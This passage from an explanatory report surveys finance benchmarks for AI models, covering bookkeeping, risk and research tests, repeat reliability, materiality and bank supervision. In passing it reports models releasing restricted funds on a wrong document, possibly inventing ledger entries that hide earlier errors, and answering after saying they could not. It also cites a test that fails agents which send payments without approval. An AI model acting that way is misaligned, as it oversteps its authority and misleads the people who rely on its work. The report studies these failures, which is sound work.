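| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.8% | 54.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 61.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.4% | 57.6% |

Fourteen models appear under matching names on both the Finance Agent and DeepFinance leaderboards, and their two sets of scores have a correlation of only about 0.23. The scores span 11 points on Finance Agent and 36 on DeepFinance. Claude Opus 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are 0.3 points apart on Finance Agent and 25 points apart on DeepFinance.

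The narrow spread is therefore better evidence about the test than about the models. The mix of questions probably helps narrow it. In June, the best scores exceeded 70% in three categories but reached only 23% in financial modelling and precedents. If nearly every model can answer the easy questions and hardly any can answer the hard ones, their average scores will be close together.

The harness may matter too. Vals AI runs every model in the same harness, while Hahn and colleagues run each one in the software its users would most likely choose, such as Claude Code for Claude. This difference could help explain why GPT-6 Astra came first on DeepFinance and 31st on Finance Agent, although the tasks also differ a lot.

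### Closing the books of a simulated company

Mercor built its bookkeeping benchmark, *APEX-Accounting*, with Ramp. Forty-two accounting experts helped create its ten simulated companies, each at the end of a month. The 160 tasks include 61 reconciliations, in which the model compares two records and explains any differences. The rest involve entering transactions, explaining differences from a budget and preparing schedules of costs. A typical task needs seven or eight files, and the designers planted contradictions among the files.

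In one practice task, a law firm pays costs on behalf of clients and expects to recover them, so it should record them as an asset. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to compare the firm's list of these costs with the matching account. Both showed zero, and the model concluded that the accounts needed no correction.

But the firm had recorded $23,500 of recoverable lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense, so they were missing from both records. The firm's assets and profit were each $23,500 too low. The model had found the bills but hadn't opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the money. It still met 11 of the 24 criteria, because the rest of its comparison was sound.

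In the July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 led with 56.4% of criteria met, followed by Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5%. Of the 160 tasks, there were 93 that no model fully solved in any of its eight attempts. The scores are low partly because the builders selected tasks on which three earlier models had done badly. Mercor's later study with human accountants used four simplified tasks that were much easier for models, and Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on them.

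A review of 74 low-scoring attempts by the top three models found that most of the errors were in reasoning, such as relying on the wrong source, and none were in using the tools. In one case, Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

The leaderboard for Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now lists 100 tasks and 1,475 criteria, so newer scores aren't directly comparable with those from July.

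### Long statements and trading programs

In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (July 2026), Tong, Zhang and colleagues test one part of this work, picking the right figures out of full financial statements. Their FinIndices benchmark has 640 test questions, each with up to about 32,000 tokens of statements. They add statements from irrelevant periods as distractors and sometimes leave out a necessary statement, in which case the correct answer is "Insufficient information".

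Many companies report revenue as a running total from the start of the year, so finding one quarter's revenue requires subtraction. If revenue is 58 for the first six months and 90 for the first nine, third-quarter revenue is 32, but a model that copies the nine-month total will answer 90.

In 157 of the questions, the model has to fill in a table, with about eight values on average, and it passes only if every value is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 111 of these questions (70.70%) when given the formulas and 60 (38.22%) without them. If errors were independent, accuracy per value would have fallen from about 96% to 88%.

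Tong and colleagues conclude that models match patterns without understanding the formulas. Unstated conventions could explain part of the fall, since analysts define measures such as free cash flow in several ways. The marking software checks only that each correct value appears somewhere in the table, so a model that swapped two columns would still pass.

*QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has 1,575 items, of which 660 test knowledge, 855 test calculation and 60 require the model to turn a trading rule into a working program. It runs each program on past prices of American shares and funds, then compares the results with those of an expert's program.

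Suppose the rule is to hold a fund whenever its average price over the last 20 days is above its average over the last 50. A program that used today's closing price to decide on a purchase this morning would use information no trader had that morning. The code would run, but its results would differ from the expert's. The comparison between the program's results and the expert's covers the yearly return, the largest fall from a peak, and two ratios of return to risk.

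Matching the expert's results doesn't mean the strategy is profitable, because the expert's version could lose money too. The average errors leave out programs that fail to run, so a model that completed only ten easy tasks could show smaller errors than one that completed fifty. Kang and colleagues report both the errors and the share of programs that ran, so readers can check for this. Most of the open models they tested in late 2025 failed to produce working strategies.

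### A company that ranked its own system first

Samaya AI, which sells an AI system to professional investors, published *FrontierFinance*, a benchmark of investment research, in summer 2026. It is separate from the spreadsheet-building benchmark of the same name. It has 220 research requests and 11,543 criteria, and three model judges decide by majority whether an answer meets each criterion. The easiest requests need a single fact, such as the number of employees at US Steel. One of the hardest is to screen for large biotechnology companies with recent trial results, then analyze the one on which analysts disagree most.

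Samaya's own system came first with 56.0%. Claude Fable 5 scored 49.2% and Kimi K3 46.4%, both in an open-source harness. Samaya AI (2026) announced the benchmark in the same headline as its system's win over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Besides the commercial interest, Samaya had a practical advantage. Its experts wrote more than 4,500 requests, and the company released 220 of them and kept about 4,300 for internal development and future releases. Samaya could therefore improve its system on thousands of unreleased requests written by the same people in the same style as the test, while its competitors couldn't. It also published the marking code, so others can rerun the comparison, but a rerun wouldn't remove that advantage.

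The results are more useful for showing which kinds of research are difficult. The best systems scored only 33% on searches for investment ideas and 39% on questions about whole industries or the economy. Even with its advantages, Samaya's system met 80% of the essential criteria on the easiest third of the requests and 37% on the hardest.

### What tools change on their own

These benchmarks differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show the effect of the tools. Sugiura and colleagues isolated that effect better by giving twelve models the same Japanese exam questions with and without a terminal and web access.

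| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8% | 96.4% | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6% | 97.3% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8% | 94.2% | 5.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 92.9% | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 73.1% | 91.5% | 18.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7% | 87.6% | 29.9 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 12.4 points behind the leader without tools and 4.4 points behind with them. Part of this narrowing was inevitable, because Fable 5 and Astra were already close to 100% and had little room to improve. Comparing error rates allows for this. Kimi lost about four times as many marks as the leader without tools, and still lost 2.6 times as many with them.

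The four sampled models searched the web on 56% to 66% of questions but did calculations on only 9% to 28%. They most often consulted the government's database of laws. So the tools mainly supplied missing knowledge, which fits the earlier finding that these models rarely make calculation errors.

This gain may not carry over to work like the Corliss deal, where the hard part is deciding which facts in the files to use. An exam question states the client's circumstances, so the model only has to look up the law.

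### What realism costs

A professional would need about 570 hours to do all 21 DeepFinance tasks once, which helps explain why there are so few. Hahn and colleagues report how long people take but give no human score to compare with the models' 57.6%. QuantEval likewise has only 60 coding tasks, because each needs a program written by an expert, a check of its results and a further review.

Marking also takes a lot of work. Hahn and colleagues ran 22 configurations ten times on each task, which required about 388,000 separate judgements at an average of 84 criteria per task. The model fees were only about $16,000. Mercor's team uses a model to mark APEX-Accounting, after comparing its marks with those of experts on 1,687 criteria. Its marks matched those of the majority of experts on 97.1% of the criteria.

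Scores also depend on how much the model may spend. With a limit of $1 per task on APEX-Accounting, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2% and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8%. With a limit of $50, Fable 5 led by about 3 points but spent an average of $32 per attempt, compared with $5 for Muse Spark. A firm could reasonably choose either model, depending on its budget.

Evidence is mixed on how much the harness affects scores. Mercor's team tested eight models in a simple harness and in one modelled on Ramp's own software. The average score was only 1.2 points higher in the Ramp-style harness, although Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points. Samaya reports that the harness strongly affects its results. Its tasks require searching the open web, where some models wasted effort on incorrect web addresses produced from memory. Mercor's APEX-Accounting puts the files in the model's folder, so better search software would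 help more with Samaya's tasks.

Samaya is a complete commercial system, while Fable 5 ran in general-purpose software, so Samaya's lead doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. Sugiura and colleagues tried two or three harnesses with each model and reported the best result, which favours the models tested with three. DeepFinance scores also apply to a model together with its harness, so the same model could score differently in a bank's own software.

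## Why a high score does not establish reliability in financial work

In the earlier liquidity example from Yousefi and colleagues, a downgrade disqualifies some of a bank's liquid assets and cuts its liquidity coverage ratio from 111.11% to 93.33%. International rules set a minimum of 100% so that the bank can cover its cash outflows during a month of stress. The bank appears to have $5 million to spare under the first figure, but it is $3 million short. A model that does the division correctly but misses the downgrade gives the bank the wrong advice, and a headline score doesn't measure how often that happens.

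### Right sums, wrong decisions

RiskReason tests for this kind of mistake more directly than most finance benchmarks. These are the overall results, with one attempt per task and strict scoring.

| Model | All tasks | Standard tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.2% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 87.3% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.4% | 82.3% | 90.0% |
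| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.9% | 82.3% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 44.9% | 46.9% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 44.9% | 49.7% | 16.7% |
| Fin-o1-8B | 28.8% | 33.1% | 3.3% |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 6.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

Some of the failures behind these figures would have led to bad decisions. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to check a probability of default against a monitoring threshold of 15%. It correctly calculated 13.39% on the current evidence and 23.62% under stress. The rule applied to the stressed figure, but the model compared the current figure with the threshold and reported no breach.

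GPT-6 Sol and Luna calculated that a bank's core capital was falling, then accepted a claim that the bank was strengthening its capital. Such a claim can look plausible because the capital ratio, which is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, may rise while capital falls. If capital drops from $100 million to $95 million while risk-weighted assets (a total that counts riskier assets more heavily) shrink from $1,000 million to $900 million, the ratio rises from 10% to 10.6%.

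Phi-4 proposed asset sales that would have left a bank's core capital at about 5.61% of its risk-weighted assets, below the required 6%. For a bank with $1 billion of risk-weighted assets, the shortfall would be $3.9 million. In another task, the model treated a $12 million repayment as an increase in debt, which distorted every interest payment it calculated afterwards.

A model can also reach the right decision from a wrong number. Luna converted some collateral incorrectly and understated how much a bank had at risk, but still concluded that the bank should escalate the case. A grader who checked only the decision would have missed the error, and in a closer case the same error could have changed the decision.

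These cases show some of the ways models fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because Yousefi and colleagues reviewed some failures closely and others hardly at all, and had complete responses from Claude but not from the Gemini models. Claude's 9.8% failure rate also doesn't measure how often it made bad decisions. One of its 20 failures was an answer cut off at the length limit, and others were due to labels, signs or a doubtful answer key.

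### When the model should ask a question

Suppose a client wants to know the first year's depreciation on a machine that cost $100,000 and will last five years. The answer is $20,000 if the company spreads the cost evenly, or $40,000 if it uses the double-declining method, which charges more in the early years. An accountant who doesn't know which method the company uses has to ask.

Few benchmarks reward a model for asking questions. Mercor's team wrote 24 tasks for *APEX-Accounting* in which the model should have refused or asked for clarification, but removed them before choosing the final set because there were too few and a person would have had to answer the model's questions.

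For *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected exam-style questions in English and Chinese, then rewrote many of them to leave out something a solver needs, such as the valuation method or the accounting standard. In a further version, they replaced the original correct option with "none of the above". The table gives the share of answers marked correct in each version.

| Model | English: complete | Condition removed | None of the above | Chinese: complete | Condition removed | None of the above |
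|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | 80.6% | 89.0% | 68.2% | 80.8% | 68.5% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 84.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8% | 89.6% | 70.1% | 69.4% | 80.5% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 78.4% | 88.8% | 59.9% | 76.3% | 92.0% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.6% | 86.3% | 56.9% | 81.1% | 80.0% | 36.2% |

All five models seem to score higher in English when the question leaves out information. But these incomplete questions are still marked against the original answer, which the remaining information no longer justifies. A model can therefore get the mark by guessing the missing assumption, but is marked wrong if it points out the gap instead.

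The "none of the above" version is more informative because a lucky guess no longer helps. The five models averaged 52.5% across both languages. In one printed example, GPT-5.1-mini responded that it couldn't answer the question but still chose 10 basis points. Fin-R1-7B, a small model specialised in finance, averaged about 81% and often identified the missing fact in its explanations.

However, both rewritten questions that Dai and colleagues print look answerable, which weakens the test. One asks what structural characteristic a partnership needs for pass-through taxation, and the key's answer, that income is taxed only at the level of the individual partners, follows from the definition. If many of the questions are like this, the last version mainly measures whether a model can reject wrong options, and the English scores in the middle version may be higher because the questions are easier.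 The models are also old by late 2026 standards.

### Finding errors in someone else's document

Much of the work in finance consists of checking what somebody else wrote. A report might claim that railway passenger numbers grew 10.9% in 2024, while its own table gives 4.085 billion passengers for 2024 and 3.865 billion for 2023. The growth was really

(4.085 − 3.865) / 3.865 = 5.7%

Exam questions rarely test this skill, because a candidate can assume that the figures in the question are right.

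In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 Chinese financial documents. Some errors, such as a date of 30 February, need no expertise to spot. Others require knowing financial terms or comparing distant parts of the document. GPT-4o wrote the errors, and five financial experts checked them.

A reviewer can miss errors or raise false alarms, so performance is measured by both recall, the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds, and precision, the share of the reviewer's flags that are correct. The table compares GPT-4o with two second-year finance students, who reviewed 100 of the documents, chosen at random.

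| Type of error | GPT-4o: recall | GPT-4o: precision | Students: recall | Students: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78.8% | 39.2% | 60.6% | 83.3% |
| Financial knowledge | 52.4% | 43.2% | 44.7% | 85.0% |
| Reasoning across the document | 57.4% | 28.4% | 44.0% | 84.6% |

GPT-4o found more errors than the students in every category, but most of its flags were wrong. Overall, its recall was 67.1% and its precision 37.8%. At those rates, for every 100 planted errors, it would find 67 and raise about 110 false alarms.

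F1, the usual way to combine precision and recall, is twice their product divided by their sum. GPT-4o's F1 is 48.3% and the students' is 63.6%, even though the students missed more errors. Which reviewer is better depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the time wasted on a false alarm. An auditor who has time to check every flag might prefer GPT-4o.

The marking understates how many errors GPT-4o noticed, because a flag counts only if the model also names the right type of error. GPT-4o noticed that "square meters per day" was wrong for a quantity of waste, but got no credit because it called this a formatting error instead of a wrong unit. However, GPT-4o also wrote the planted errors and helped to filter them, which may have made them easier for it to recognise and raised its score.

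Newer models probably do better, but the evidence is limited. GPT-5 found half of the errors in a set of 56 English documents, with a precision of 57%. He et al. ran the GPT models on the Chinese documents in May 2025 and don't report results for any of the leading models of 2026.

### Getting the same task right every time

Most finance benchmarks, including RiskReason, give a model one attempt at each question. RiskReason's results therefore can't show whether Claude would pass the same 185 tasks again. A company that closes its books every month needs a model that succeeds each time.

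Repeat reliability measures this by counting a task only if the model succeeds on every one of *k* attempts. If the model's chance of success on task *i* is *p*ᵢ, and the attempts are independent, then over *n* tasks

single-attempt accuracy = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

repeat reliability = (*p*₁ᵏ + *p*₂ᵏ + … + *p*ₙᵏ) / *n*

Two models can have the same accuracy and very different repeat reliability. Suppose one model solves the same 90% of tasks every time and never solves the rest, while another has a 90% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both have 90% accuracy, but over eight attempts the first model's repeat reliability is 90% and the second's is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The first model is easier to work with, because a firm can learn which tasks not to give it.

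Finance benchmarks rarely test a model on the same task more than once. *APEX-Accounting* includes eight attempts at each bookkeeping task. In *CFAgentBench*, Srivastava (2026) tested agents five times on each of 40 construction-finance tasks, such as matching invoices to job costs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers business software more generally, includes 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks.

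| Test | Model | Attempts | Success on one attempt | Success on all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *APEX-Accounting* | Claude Fable 5 | 8 | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| *APEX-Accounting* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| *CFAgentBench* | Best of three open-weight models | 5 | 67% | 38% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 46.9% |

The *APEX-Accounting* figures are low partly because a model must meet every criterion for a task to succeed. Deliberately choosing hard tasks would also have removed many that a model solves every time. Fable 5's 1.9% is about three tasks out of 160.

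The construction-finance result is more worrying in one respect, because the best model lost 43% of its successes when it had to repeat them, even though Srivastava had turned off the random variation that normally makes a model's answers differ from run to run. He attributes this to small differences in how the servers process each request, which a company using the model would face too. With 40 tasks, the Wilson interval for the 38% runs from about 24% to 53%.

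GPT-6 Astra was much steadier, with a repeat reliability of 46.9%. If it had a 58.3% chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so this result means that it nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, so a demonstration of its best attempts would make it look excellent, but its repeat reliability was only 17.6%.

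Models can be very reliable across repeated runs on easier work. Claude Fable 5 got full marks in all three runs of the Japanese bank counter exam, and Claude Opus 5 did so in all 20 attempts at Mercor's simplified month-end tasks. But consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model could use the wrong depreciation method every time.

### A small error rate and a thousand entries

An accuracy of 99% would lead most finance leaderboards, but bookkeeping involves many entries. If a model gets each one right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 100 entries all right is

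0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366, or 37%

Review removes some of the errors. If a model makes 1,000 entries with an error rate of 2%, and a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, the expected number left is

1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.80) = 4

The chance that no error gets through is less than 2%. For a 95% chance that 1,000 entries contain no errors after the same reviewer checks them, the model would need to be about 99.97% accurate.

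No finance benchmark described so far is large enough to establish that level of accuracy. A model would have to answer about 11,700 independent questions without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is that low. Even a perfect score on the 540 CFA Level I questions would be compatible with an error rate many times higher.

### Which errors matter

A benchmark that gives each item one mark counts all mistakes equally, although a few wrong entries in a set of accounts may do no harm. Accountants call an error material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors commonly start with a threshold of 5% of profit before tax, which is $100,000 for a company with a pre-tax profit of $2 million. A $150,000 sale recorded in the wrong year would exceed that threshold, while a $90 taxi fare in the wrong category would fall far below it.

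Size alone doesn't settle the question. Suppose the same company has $5.98 million of debt and must keep it below three times its EBITDA. With EBITDA of $2 million, the ratio is 2.99. If a model has overstated EBITDA by $20,000, the true ratio is

5.98 / 1.98 = 3.02

A company can break its loan agreement because of an error only a fifth the size of the auditor's materiality threshold. Small errors also add up if they all go in the same direction, for instance when a model records every late invoice in the following month.

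Deciding what is material therefore takes judgement about who will use the accounts and for what. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, concluded in *Testing Gen AI platforms* (September 2025) that the case for using chatbots to calculate materiality had not yet been made. This conclusion predates the best current models.

### The same mistake at every client

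A firm that uses one model for all its clients can't calculate the risk over many tasks as if errors were independent. Suppose the firm has 200 clients, and each client's accounts have a 2% chance of containing a particular mistake. If different accountants work independently, about four clients will be affected. If one model prepares all the accounts and either always or never makes the mistake, there is a 2% chance that all 200 clients are affected and a 98% chance that none are.

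The average is four in both cases, but the second case is harder to insure against and to repair. It may be easier to detect, though, because one complaint can lead the firm to check everyone. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, describe a similar risk at banks where employees build many agents on one shared platform. A fault in the platform would appear in every agent at once, and separate checks of each agent might miss it.

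Having a second model check the first is also less effective when both make the same mistakes. In one task from *APEX-Accounting*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both mistook the floor area in a new lease for the company's total, so neither would have corrected the other. If the checker shared half of the 20 errors in the earlier example and caught 80% of the rest, 12 errors would remain, compared with four if it caught 80% of all 20.

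### Errors that carry into the next month

Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so an uncorrected mistake stays in the books. If a model records a $6,000 supplier bill twice in January, the books overstate what the company owes by $6,000 at the end of every month until someone corrects the error. If the totals don't match in March, the model may also invent an entry to make them agree, which adds a second error and hides the first.

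Penrose, a New York research company, tested language models in 2025 with AccountingBench, which uses a year of records from a real software company. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models stayed within 1% of a human accountant's balances after the first month. Later, their balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Some models had recorded transactions before they had correctly interpreted the source data, and couldn't undo the resulting errors.

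If AccountingBench had ended after one month, the models would have looked nearly ready for the job. Most newer results cover only that short a period. Mercor's tasks each cover a single month-end, so Claude Opus 5's perfect scores don't show what its books would look like after a year. AccountingBench covers only one company, and the models it tested are now more than a year old, so repeating it with current models would be very useful.

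### People make mistakes too

Accountants make errors too, so a model's errors matter mainly in comparison with theirs. He and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 18% of accountants made financial errors at least daily and 59% made several a month. Auditors often miss errors even after extensive checks, according to *AuditBench*, a benchmark for auditing financial statements. The licensed accountants in Mercor's study averaged 37%.

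Firms already deal with human error through review, reconciliation and limits on who may approve a payment. A fair comparison between a model and an accountant therefore includes the checks on each one's work. Suppose an accountant makes errors in 3% of 1,000 entries and a reviewer catches 60% of them, which leaves 12. A model with an error rate of 2% makes 20 errors, so the reviewer must catch more than 40% of them to leave fewer than 12. If the model's work looks so polished that the reviewer catches only 30%, 14 errors remain, which is more than with the accountant even though the model is more accurate.

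Some evidence from practice favours combining people with models. Public Accountant reports that, in a study by researchers at Stanford and MIT, accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools finished the month-end close 7.5 days sooner, with more detailed ledgers and no loss of quality. If the accountants chose whether to use the tools, part of the difference may come from the accountants rather than the tools. Still, unlike an exam score, the study measured the work that a firm delivers.

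Srivastava points out that an agent that codes 80% of invoices correctly may be worse than no agent, because somebody has to check its work to find the other 20%. In his test, when a task involves a payment, the agent must prepare it and stop for human approval. It fails if it sends the money, even if the amount and recipient are right.

### What supervisors require

Banks have long had to validate the models they use for purposes such as credit scoring. But Hsu and colleagues report that SR 26-2, the guidance on model risk that US federal banking agencies issued in April 2026, excludes generative AI and AI agents, the systems that finance benchmarks test. Banks still have general duties to manage their risks, but this guidance doesn't cover how to validate a language model. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles for banks' model risk include validation by people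 independent of the model's developers.

Hsu, a former acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks, and his colleagues propose a standard record for each agent. The bank would state how independently the agent works, where it may operate, which actions it may take and which controls limit it. The bank would then test these claims through repeated runs in the setting where the agent is used. An agent that failed a critical safety test would not be approved, however high its average score.

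The proposal addresses two problems that a benchmark score leaves open. A claim that a person approves the agent's actions fails if the logs show that they accept everything automatically. A material change, such as a new version of the model, can void the approval or require fresh tests, so a bank couldn't keep relying on last year's results. The proposal is still a working draft, and several of its authors work for MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks and would have a role in such a scheme.
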